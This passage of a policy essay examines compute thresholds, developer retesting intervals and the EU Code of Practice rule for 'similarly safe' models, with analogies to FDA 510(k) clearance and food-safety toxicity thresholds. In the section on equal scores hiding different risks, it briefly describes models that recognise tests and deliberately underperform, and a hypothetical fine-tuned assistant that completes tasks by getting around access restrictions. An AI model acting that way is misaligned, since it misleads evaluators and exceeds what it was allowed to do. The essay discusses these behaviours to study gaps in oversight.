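The presumption works in only one direction, because these articles do not presume that a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP lacks high-impact capabilities. A provider whose model has them must notify the Commission regardless of how much compute it used. But the duty to evaluate applies only to models already in the class, so a provider below the threshold may never run the tests that would show its model belongs there.

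### Exemption and certification

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on mostly practical grounds. Compute is easy to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can verify it without seeing the model's design. Capability also tends to rise with compute. A developer could design a model to do badly on a particular test, but for a given training method, it cannot cut compute to escape regulation without weakening the model.

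Another advantage of training compute is that developers know it early. According to a recital of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, providers allocate compute in advance and so can tell before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. The threshold also spares most small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, at optimistic 2024 prices.

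Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because it is linked to risk only through a series of imperfect correlations. Compute correlates with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its data, loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. They do not claim that low compute proves a model safe. They would use compute only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, and let evaluations determine most of the safeguards. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise explains that the laws rely on compute because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

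A model below the threshold is therefore exempt, not certified. Many countries exempt small companies from audits because they judge that auditing every one would cost more than it is worth, but the exemption doesn't mean that an auditor has approved a company's accounts.

An exemption and a certificate also need different evidence. An exemption can be reasonable if most of the exempt models are harmless, and Heim and Koessler believe that the models filtered out are highly unlikely to cause large-scale harm. A certificate needs the coverage claim, which concerns every model below the threshold. Suppose that 1,000 models are below the threshold and two of them are dangerous. Exempting them all avoids 998 needless assessments, which may well justify the exemption. But if developers treated the exemption as a certificate, they would be treating the two dangerous models as certified too.

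California's legislature recognised this difference in SB 53, warning in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The EU's terminology is more likely to mislead, because a provider could describe a model outside the class "with systemic risk" as a model without systemic risk. Being below the compute threshold establishes only that the presumption of systemic risk does not apply.

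### How the proxy decays

Even if every model below the line were harmless when a legislature drew it, this would not remain true for long, because algorithms and training data improve. If the compute required for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that once took C₀ operations will, t years later, take:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so it falls by a factor g of nearly 3 each year. At 3× a year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations takes 10²⁵ / 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, two years later. Aaron Scher proposed a much higher rate, about 60× a year, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

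| Fall in required compute | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time to use up a tenfold safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | About 25 months |
| 10× a year | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 12 months |
| 60× a year | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | About 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied how well models from 2012 to 2023 predict text. Scher studied catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know what worked and can train on the output of stronger models. It is also the more relevant rate for a legal threshold, since the concern is that a dangerous ability, once it exists, will become available below the threshold. The 60× figure may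 be too high, but even the lowest rate in the table is fast compared with the pace of legislation.

If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a model trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2026 would match the ability of one trained with about 5.7 × 10²⁵ in 2024. It would be more capable than the 405-billion-parameter model of 2024, which was well above the EU's threshold, but it would still be below that threshold.

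Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by using distillation, which means training a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's ability with much less compute than the teacher's training took. A company that wants to release a small version of its main product might well produce it this way.

An earlier text from the New York State Senate also counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one and had spent more than $5 million on compute to do so. The 2026 amendment replaced that text with a definition that has no such clause. Like California's definition, the new one adds the compute used for later training to the total when a developer modifies an existing model. A company that fine-tunes its flagship model must therefore count the flagship's compute, but a company that trains a new model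 on the flagship's answers can probably start the count from zero, even if the resulting models are equally capable.

The EU's rules address part of this problem. A recital that Heim and Koessler quote counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which would include a teacher model's answers, but it does not expressly mention the compute used to train the teacher. The July 2025 guidelines treat smaller variants of a general-purpose model as general-purpose models, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The basic duties therefore still apply to these variants, but this treatment does not put them in the systemic-risk class.

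Developers also improve models after pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving training after pre-training out of the compute count, because it usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training and they knew of only one case above 14%. The three laws include it, which now looks like the better choice because developers have since come to use much more reinforcement learning.

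Even if a threshold counts compute used after pre-training, it can understate a model's ability, because an operation used in later training can add far more ability than one used in pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's ability as much as using 5 to 20 times the original training compute would. A legislature can account for known methods when it sets the threshold, but a new method could make models below it more capable while hardly changing their compute.

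A model trained with less compute can be more capable, as OpenAI's 2025 models suggest. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because it put more of its effort into post-training a smaller base model. GPT-5 still did better on most tests. If so, a legal compute threshold set between the two would have exempted the stronger model while covering the weaker one. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, and Epoch AI expected compute to rise again for later models, so the reversal may have been temporary.

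Some abilities appear only when people give a trained model more computing time to reason. For a model with 70 billion parameters, generating 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes very roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, about two billionths of the training compute in the earlier example. None of this counts as training compute. Two companies could therefore deploy the same model with very different abilities, depending on how long they let it reason, yet both deployments would have the same training compute under the law.

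Specialised models can be dangerous at much lower levels of compute. The US government's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, revoked in January 2025, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler doubted that such a threshold would work well for specialised biological tools. These tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on data quality. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover them, since both laws apply only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use.

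### Hooker's critique and the replies

The computer scientist Sara Hooker concluded in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, were short-sighted and unlikely to reduce risk. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. One of her examples was Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model that much smaller models had overtaken, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion. The 6ND estimate, which counts six operations per parameter per training token, gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama, about a fifth as many.

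Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They reply that Hooker overlooks the useful features of compute and misdescribes the laws, which mostly use compute to decide which models deserve attention. This is a good defence of the thresholds as triggers, but it does not help a developer that wants to use one as a certificate, because Hooker's examples are direct evidence against the coverage claim.

They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They think improvements after pre-training are unlikely to let a model match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. GPT-5 is consistent with this, since Epoch AI did not suggest a compute gap that large. But if catch-up is anywhere near 60× a year, then within a year a newer model can match one trained with over ten times more compute, and regulators would have little time to adjust.

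Regulators can respond by changing the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Hooker herself favoured thresholds that change over time.

It is less obvious which way the line should move. If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell threefold a year, the EU's line would have had to drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP within two years to keep tracking that level. A training run of that size costs about $780,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, so the line would cover many start-ups and some universities. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise the line, for example if models just above it prove harmless or society becomes better at coping with misuse.

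The threshold could instead be tied to the largest existing models, for instance at a tenth of the compute of the biggest training run. This would keep regulators' attention on the frontier, where abilities are newest and least understood. California's annual review has a similar aim, because the department must keep the definition focused on frontier models. But a threshold that moves with the frontier cannot certify the models below it, because once the most advanced models have passed a dangerous level of ability, later ones can pass it too while still being well behind the leaders. This is already a practical concern in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has rated Astra Critical.

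Regulators could supplement compute with other measures. Some developers use effective compute to decide when to test again, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now because there is no agreed way to measure it. They prefer capability tests for models above a compute threshold. That improves decisions about those models, but a dangerous model below the threshold would still go untested.

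*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a different combination, in which compute sets "a floor, not a ceiling". It also considers a system's capabilities, autonomy, field of use and purpose, and assigns the system to the strictest tier that any factor indicates. High compute can therefore put a system in a stricter tier, but a worrying test result still counts when compute is low. However, someone still has to test the low-compute models, and a compute threshold exists largely to avoid that expense.

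Regulators could close part of this gap with little effort by asking where a model came from. New York's abandoned distillation clause needed only the developer's records of the teacher model and the cost. It would have covered many small models derived from powerful ones, but not a small model whose ability came only from better algorithms.

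## When one tested model vouches for others

A typical release is a later, smaller or more specialised version of a model that the company has already tested, so the earlier results are some evidence about the new one. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the two models differ. Developers first tried to measure this difference using effective compute. The European Union now has a rule for similar models that relies mainly on test scores.

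### Retesting at intervals

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each stated how far a model could advance before it needed new dangerous-capability tests.

OpenAI chose the shortest interval. It committed to evaluating its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training, according to the blogger Zvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required evaluators to also test versions of the model fine-tuned for a particular misuse, so that they would see the worst known case.

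In May 2024, Google said it aimed to test its DeepMind models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The commentary *DeepMind's “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* pointed out that Google had not committed to this schedule.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set the interval at a fourfold increase, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. For a model that had advanced less than this, "no further testing is necessary", although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it. Anthropic measured the increase with automated tests in fields relevant to the risks. It counted fine-tuning in calendar months because it had no better measure of its effect.

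Suppose that a company has fully tested model A. It trains model B with twice as much compute, using algorithms that are 1.5 times as efficient, and then takes another step of the same size to model C. Compared with A, the effective compute is:

B: 2 × 1.5 = 3

C: 3 × 3 = 9

If the company releases both models before any time limit runs out, the three rules give these results:

| Interval | Model B | Model C |
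|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI) | Full test | Full test |
| 4× (Anthropic) | No full test | Full test |
| 6× (Google) | No full test | Full test |

Under the 4× rule, C needs a full test because the company counts from A, the last model it fully tested. If it counted from the previous release, each step would be only 3× and would never trigger a test. After five steps, the newest model would have 243 times A's effective compute, and the company would still be relying on A's test results.

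Even when a company counts correctly, an interval rule lets it rely on test results from one model, A, for a stronger model, B. B could be almost four times ahead of A without a full test, so A's results are reassuring only if A was far enough below the dangerous level. Google dealt with this by designing early warning tests that a model should pass while it was still at least a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a critical level.

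If the critical level is at 60 times A's effective compute, for example, the warning has to appear by 10 times. A model that is tested at 9.9 times and shows no warning will have its next test by 59.4 times, just before the critical level. The safety margin must therefore be at least as large as the interval between tests. The margin works only if dangerous abilities grow steadily enough with effective compute for the warning to appear when expected. An ability that appeared abruptly between two tests would go unnoticed until the second.

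If a test showed that a model was only just below a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

### From multiples to judgement

Anthropic's current policy has no such multiple. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, so a new release does not need its own report. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

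A Risk Report must present evidence about each model it covers, but Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and justify each grouping. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic goes a little further and suggests that a developer might provide one analysis for "a broad category of models" instead of repeating it for each release.

The new rule still compares each model with one that Anthropic has analysed, which prevents the gradual drift in the example above. But nobody outside the company can tell whether a model is significantly more capable, whereas a fourfold increase was at least a definite claim. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. The loss of precision may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic had always treated how to measure effective compute as an open research question.

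OpenAI and Google also changed their approach. OpenAI's April 2025 framework relies on automated tests of every covered model, and Google's current framework uses the alert thresholds described earlier. In Europe, companies now choose their own trigger points for light tests during a model's life, based on time, training compute, user access or other measures.

### The European rule for similar models

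That requirement comes from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The European Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025, and AI companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code also sets out when a company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Unlike the interval rules, this rule applies only to a model that is no more dangerous than the reference.

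A company applies the rule to one risk at a time. The chapter names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For a given risk, a safe reference model must meet three conditions:

1. Either the model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.
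2. The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the company's own models. For another developer's model, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

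1. After identifying the risks, the company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant, up-to-date light benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible error. The company may disregard a minor increase in ability if it does not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it greater.

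In the notation used earlier, if a is the reference model and m the new one, the argument is:

r(m, D′) ≤ r(a, D) ≤ R

The full assessment of the reference model supports the second inequality, and the three conditions for the new model support the first. D′ stands for the conditions under which the company will deploy the new model. The company now needs only one claim about a known model and another about how the new model differs from it, instead of a coverage claim about every model below some threshold. This argument is much easier to check than one based on training compute.

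It also excuses the company from less than one might expect:

| Duty | For a similarly safe model |
|---|---|
| Tests by independent outside evaluators before release | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for that risk |
| Updating the Model Report every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | Not required if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
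| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | Not required |
| Publishing a summary of the company's safety framework | Not required if all its models are similarly safe |
| Identifying risks, running internal evaluations, sending a Model Report to the AI Office, reporting serious incidents | Still required |

The rule mostly removes duties that would let outsiders check the company's work. No provision expressly excuses the company from its own evaluations, and the company must explain in the Model Report how both models meet their conditions. The chapter refers to "exempted and/or reduced" parts of the assessment and says scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, so a company could argue for lighter internal tests. But the company in the first section could not use the rule to release its small model without any tests.

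A separate provision uses a simpler comparison to exempt some models from all the chapter's security duties. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Presumably a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. The provision specifies no benchmarks or safety margin for the comparison.

If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference or carry out all the duties it had skipped. A single discovery could therefore undermine the case for a whole family of models. The company may not keep selling a model it knows to be dangerous during those six months, because a signatory may only proceed with a model whose risks it has determined to be acceptable. But outside evaluators might not examine the related models until the six months have passed.

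### An invented family

Suppose a company has fully assessed a flagship model and wants to use it as the reference for two others. Mini is a smaller, cheaper version, and Coder is a version with extra training on software. The company runs four light benchmarks of 400 questions each and scores them as percentages.

The chapter requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty such as measurement error, but does not say how wide. The company can work out a minimum from the number of questions. For a model that gets half the questions right, where the error is largest, the standard error of its score is:

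√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, about 3.54 points. To be 95% confident that the new model is not really better than the flagship, the company needs it to score at least 1.645 × 3.54, or about 5.8 points, lower. It rounds this up to six. (Comparing the models question by question could justify a smaller margin, because both answer the same questions.)

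| Benchmark | Flagship | Highest score allowed | Mini | Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 72 | 66 | 58 | 65 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 55 | 49 | 41 | 47 |
| Finding flaws in software | 48 | 42 | 30 | 61 |
| Long tasks on a computer | 40 | 34 | 22 | 46 |

Mini scores below the limit on every benchmark, so it meets the score condition for all the risks these benchmarks cover. Coder fails the condition for cyberattacks because it scores 13 points higher than the flagship at finding software flaws. The company must therefore have outside evaluators test Coder for that risk.

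Coder could still count as similarly safe for biological weapons, where it scores just below both limits, depending on which benchmarks the company considers relevant. If the company thinks the ability to do long computer tasks would help someone plan and design a weapon, Coder fails for that risk too. The chapter lets the company choose, but the company must defend its choice to the AI Office.

The size of the margin is also debatable. A six-point margin requires the new model to score clearly below the flagship, but the chapter also lets a company disregard small increases above the flagship's score. A cautious company and a permissive one would reach opposite conclusions about a model that scored 71 on biology knowledge, and both could claim to follow the text.

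Low scores alone do not clear Mini either. Suppose the company offers the flagship only through its own servers, where classifiers block dangerous requests, but releases Mini's weights for anyone to download. Users could then remove Mini's safeguards. Because this is a new route to harm and a known difference, Mini would probably fail the other two conditions with the same scores. The chapter's comparisons also apply to a single version of a model, so passing as a chat service would not clear a version of Mini with extra tools.

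### When equal scores hide different risks

The rule's first weakness is that some models become reference models without an assessment under the chapter. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement that the experts who led the drafting published on the same day as the final text. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the European market. All three can therefore meet the first condition for a reference model, whatever their developers' tests showed.

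Anthropic released one of them, Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3 as a precaution. The company could still argue that the risk was acceptable with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. A related model with the same biology scores but no classifiers should then fail the comparison, because its safeguards differ. A company that overlooked this difference could judge other models safe by comparing them with one that had worried its own developer.

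One defence of admitting older models is that people had used them for about 17 months by December 2026, so serious problems might have come to light. This is useful evidence about common harms, but it reveals little about rare ones. If a type of disaster occurs at random at a constant rate, then seeing none in T years rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T a year. For 17 months, or 1.42 years, that is:

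3 / 1.42 ≈ 2.1 a year

A record with no disasters is therefore compatible with an expected rate of two disasters a year, far above the limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues sketched.

Light benchmarks can also miss the ability that matters. They usually measure how often a model succeeds in one attempt, but a cheap model can make many. Suppose that the flagship finds a working attack on a computer system in 30% of attempts, and that Mini does so in only 10% but costs a tenth as much to run. For the price of one attempt with the flagship, an attacker can make ten with Mini. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

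1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

For that budget, the model with the lower score is more than twice as useful to the attacker. This advantage holds only where the attacker can easily recognise a success, such as breaking into a system. It would matter much less in laboratory work, where each attempt also takes time and materials. Samwald and colleagues list a model's speed and capacity for parallel work among the possible sources of risk, so a careful company should consider this. It would have to do so under the first or third condition, because the problem would not appear in the benchmark scores.

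A model that can recognise a test and deliberately underperform may look weaker than a reference model that is no more capable. The chapter requires evaluators to minimise this kind of deception and applies its general evaluation standards to the light benchmarks too.

Fine-tuning creates a different problem because it can change what a model tends to do without changing what it can do. Suppose a company turns a copy of its flagship into an office assistant by rewarding it whenever it completes a task. The copy still scores 72 on biology knowledge and 48 on finding flaws in software, the same as the flagship. But it has also learned to complete more tasks by getting around access restrictions, which the flagship rarely did. Comparing the two models' scores on knowledge and skill would not reveal this change.

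The third condition does cover differences in propensity, but only those the company knows of or has reasonable grounds to suspect. A company that doesn't test for such differences may not know of any. The best protection is the duty to run internal evaluations, which must assess a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. If companies run these evaluations in full, a similarly safe model will have been tested for both. If they treat similarity as a reason to reduce them, the rule is weakest for loss of control, the risk that depends most on what a model tends to do.

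The chapter also requires a company to update its Model Report when an incident or near miss involving a similar model materially undermines its case for safety. Such an event involving the reference model can therefore lead to a review of the models that depend on it. Under an ordinary certificate based on a compute threshold, an accident involving one model would not lead to a review of the others below the threshold.

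### Chains of comparison

Suppose that a company compares B with A, then C with B, then D with C. If each comparison overlooks an increase in risk of up to ε, the error after n steps can reach nε:

r(mₙ) ≤ r(a) + nε

If each new model may score up to two points higher on a benchmark than the one before it, the tenth new model could score 20 points higher than the only one that anybody had fully assessed, even though each comparison would look reasonable on its own.

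The European text does not expressly permit or forbid such chains. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment, which every signatory must carry out before releasing a model. A company could therefore argue that B has completed it, even though B's similarity to A excused it from outside testing. But the provision on lost status requires a company to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment. This implies that a model with exempted parts has not yet completed it, so B should not be able to serve as a reference. This reading fits the chapter's purpose better, but the AI Office could remove the doubt by stating it expressly.

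US regulation allows such chains for medical devices. Under the 510(k) route, a company can bring many kinds of device to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market the same way. Devices sold before the law changed in 1976 can also serve as predicates, much as the European chapter allows models from before July 2025. Most applications do not include a clinical trial.

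The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR hip implant, in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup, through this route in 2005. DePuy recalled it worldwide in 2010, after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the chain of predicates back through dozens of devices to hip implants from before 1976. Some of the predicates were metal-on-metal designs that surgeons had since abandoned.

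The case shows two separate faults. Small differences added up over many steps, and an old device could still be used to support later ones despite its poor record. The European rule handles the second fault better. If a reference model loses its status, the company has to replace it or complete the missing duties, whereas a device's failure does not automatically cancel the clearance of later devices that relied on it. Whether Europe has avoided the first fault depends on how the AI Office interprets the text.

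A ban on chains would only require each comparison to start from a model that someone had assessed directly. A company could still replace an old reference model with a newer one whenever it completed a full assessment of the newer model, including outside tests.

### The case for testing fewer variants

The main argument for applying one model's test results to others is that skilled evaluators are scarce. Anthropic's experience supports this argument. In October 2024, the company lengthened its maximum interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and improving their methods.

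A rough calculation shows the possible saving under the European rule. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. If a company releases 12 small variants a year and outside evaluators test each one separately for the four named risks, the total is:

12 × 4 × 20 = 960 working days

That would occupy a team for nearly four years. Evaluators could share some of the work between variants, but even half as much would be a lot of work for models that are probably weaker than the flagship. Because suitable evaluators are hard to find, the chapter allows a company to proceed without them if it has made a genuine early search and found none. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

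The experts who led the chapter's drafting also expected the number of covered models to grow. They assumed the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the EU's compute threshold within a few years. Many of those models would be well behind the frontier by then, and a rule for similar models would free evaluators to study the strongest ones.

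This is a good argument for sparing Mini from a full round of outside tests if the company offers it under the same conditions as the flagship. It is weaker for Coder or the office assistant, because their extra training was meant to change what they can do or how they behave. It also depends on the saved effort going into testing stronger models, which the chapter does not require. A regulator could still save most of that effort by having outside evaluators test a random sample of the exempted variants. Testing one variant in six would take 160 working days instead of 960, and companies would not know in advance which comparisons the evaluators would check.

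As of December 2026, no company appears to have announced that it relied on the European rule. That is weak evidence that none has, because a company that uses the rule sends its justification to the AI Office and no longer has to publish a summary of the Model Report. The AI Office may therefore know how well these comparisons work in practice long before anyone else can tell.

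## Dose limits for untested chemicals and slightly radioactive materials

Food contains traces of thousands of chemicals that nobody has fully tested for toxicity. They include flavourings, impurities in food additives and the substances that pesticides turn into inside a plant, and chemists keep finding more as laboratory instruments improve. Toxicologists clear many of them with the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC), a daily intake so low that a chemical is unlikely to harm anyone who stays below it. Nuclear regulators have a comparable rule for slightly radioactive scrap metal and rubble. Both rules limit how much of a substance reaches a person, so they can allow a trace of something that would be dangerous in larger amounts.

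### Deriving a limit from tested chemicals

The toxicologist Ian Munro and his colleagues proposed the TTC in 1996, according to *Application of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) in Food Safety* (Serafimova, Coja and Kass, 2021). The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, now uses it under the rules in *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019).

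Munro's group started from animal studies of 613 chemicals, including drugs, food ingredients, and industrial and agricultural chemicals. The studies provided 2,941 no-effect doses, each the highest daily dose at which researchers saw no harm. Many chemicals had several, for different species or kinds of harm, and the group kept only the most cautious figure for each chemical. They also divided the no-effect doses from shorter studies by three to allow for longer exposure.

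The group then sorted the chemicals into three classes using a scheme that Cramer, Ford and Hall had published in 1978. The scheme assigns each chemical to a class based on the answers to 33 questions, mostly about the chemical's structure.

| Cramer class | Kind of structure | Chemicals tested | 5th percentile of no-effect doses (mg/kg a day) | TTC (µg/kg a day) | TTC for a 60 kg adult (µg a day) |
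|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Simple, and the body breaks it down efficiently | 137 | 3 | 30 | 1,800 |
| II | Less innocuous than class I, but without features that suggest toxicity | 28 | 0.9 | 9 | 540 |
| III | Gives no strong reason to presume safety, or suggests toxicity | 448 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 90 |

To set the limit for a class, Munro's group found the 5th percentile of its no-effect doses, the value that 95% of them exceed, and divided it by 100. Regulators routinely use this factor when they extrapolate from animals to people. By convention, it allows a tenfold difference between species and another tenfold difference between individuals. For class III the calculation is:

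0.15 mg/kg ÷ 100 = 0.0015 mg/kg = 1.5 µg/kg a day

1.5 µg/kg × 60 kg = 90 µg a day

That is little more than the weight of a grain of table salt.

The limit does not guarantee that every class III chemical is harmless below 90 µg. Of the 448 tested chemicals, 22 (about 5%) have a no-effect dose below 0.15 mg/kg. If an untested chemical's no-effect dose were 0.05 mg/kg, the TTC would be 1/33 of that dose instead of 1/100. The TTC would exceed the no-effect dose only for a chemical more than 100 times as toxic as one at the 5th percentile. The coverage claim is therefore probabilistic, and EFSA's guidance states that exposure below the threshold has a low probability of harming health.

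This probability also depends on whether untested chemicals resemble the tested ones. Munro's group needed chemicals with good data, mostly ones already in commerce, so the limits may not suit a chemical with an unusual structure. The limits have some independent support for more ordinary structures. Other researchers have since recalculated them from different databases, including one for cosmetics, and their results generally agree with Munro's.

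### Stricter limits for suspect groups

For most kinds of harm, toxicologists assume that a small enough dose has no effect. They make an exception for chemicals that damage DNA, because a single altered cell could in principle grow into a cancer. For these chemicals, they choose a lifetime cancer risk they are willing to accept, such as one in a million, and estimate the dose that corresponds to it.

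Kroes and colleagues used a database of animal cancer studies to derive a TTC of 0.0025 µg/kg a day for these chemicals, or 0.15 µg for a 60 kg adult, which is 600 times lower than the limit for class III. EFSA applies it to any chemical that evidence suggests may react with DNA or cause cancer, even if nobody has shown that it does.

Organophosphates and carbamates, two chemical families that include many insecticides, have a limit of 0.3 µg/kg a day, or 18 µg for a 60 kg adult. Kroes and colleagues had examined whether chemicals that poison the nervous system needed their own limit. The 5th percentile for organophosphates was about a tenth of that for the other nerve poisons, which were similar to ordinary class III chemicals. Regulators could therefore give one family a stricter limit without lowering the limit for the whole class.

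### The steps of EFSA's decision tree

EFSA's 2019 guidance arranges the limits in order, starting with the strictest. An assessor estimates how much of the chemical people take in and then works through these steps:

1. Check that the method applies. The assessor looks for existing toxicity data, for a legal duty to supply such data, and for membership of an excluded group.
2. Decide whether the chemical might damage DNA or cause cancer. If so, the limit is 0.0025 µg/kg a day.
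3. If not, decide whether it is an organophosphate or a carbamate. If so, the limit is 0.3 µg/kg a day.
4. If it is neither, find its Cramer class and apply the limit of 1.5, 9 or 30 µg/kg a day.

If the intake is below the limit, the assessor can conclude that harm is improbable. An intake above the limit does not mean that the chemical is dangerous, but the assessor then needs another method, such as an assessment based on tests of the chemical. An assessor may also start with the strictest limit, 0.0025 µg/kg. If the intake is below that, the chemical passes whether or not it damages DNA.

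When assessors need to know whether a chemical could damage DNA but have no laboratory results, they compare it with similar chemicals and run computer models that predict DNA damage from chemical structure. EFSA recommends using at least two independent models, because each has gaps that depend on the data and rules it was built from.

Suppose that a food contains 0.2 mg per kilogram of a class III impurity that raises no concern about DNA. An adult of 60 kg who eats a lot of this food has 300 g a day, and a child of 12 kg has 120 g:

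Adult: 0.2 mg/kg × 0.3 kg = 60 µg, and 60 / 60 = 1.0 µg/kg

Child: 0.2 mg/kg × 0.12 kg = 24 µg, and 24 / 12 = 2.0 µg/kg

The adult's intake is below the limit of 1.5 µg/kg, but the child's is above it, so the impurity needs a fuller assessment. EFSA asks assessors to estimate the intake of people who eat unusually large amounts, and to check groups such as children separately, because children eat more for their weight. Special rules apply to infants under 16 weeks, whose bodies are less able to break down and excrete chemicals.

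If the assessor mistakenly put the impurity in class II, the limit would be 9 µg/kg and the child's intake would pass easily. The Cramer scheme's original 33 rules put several quite toxic substances in class I or II, so Toxtree, a free program that applies the scheme, also offers a version with five extra rules. Programs and experts can also classify the same chemical differently, so EFSA requires assessors to document how they reached the class.

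### Where the method does not apply

EFSA excludes inorganic substances, proteins, nanomaterials, radioactive substances, metals and compounds of silicon with carbon because Munro's database did not represent them. It also excludes carcinogens so potent that even the strictest limit may be too high, including nitrosamines and chemicals similar to aflatoxin, a mould poison. It excludes steroids because they can act as hormones at very low doses, and substances such as dioxins because small daily intakes can accumulate in the body to a large dose over the years.

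The list of chemicals excluded from the TTC changes as evidence comes in. EFSA used to exclude hydrazines, a family of nitrogen compounds. It now lets assessors apply the TTC to them because only two of the 57 with data exceeded a cancer risk of one in a million at the limit for DNA-damaging chemicals. Silicon compounds were added to the list because experts noticed that the original database contained none.

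EFSA also forbids assessors to use the TTC in place of toxicity data that EU food law requires. A company seeking approval for a new pesticide must carry out extensive studies, however little of it people will eat. Assessors may use the TTC for many of the substances that the pesticide turns into, because the law doesn't require the same studies for them and chemists cannot always make enough of them to test. The same distinction applies to food additives and their unavoidable impurities. Without this rule, a company could predict a low intake of a chemical it deliberately adds to food and so avoid paying to test it. Where good data on a chemical already exist, assessors must use them instead of the TTC.

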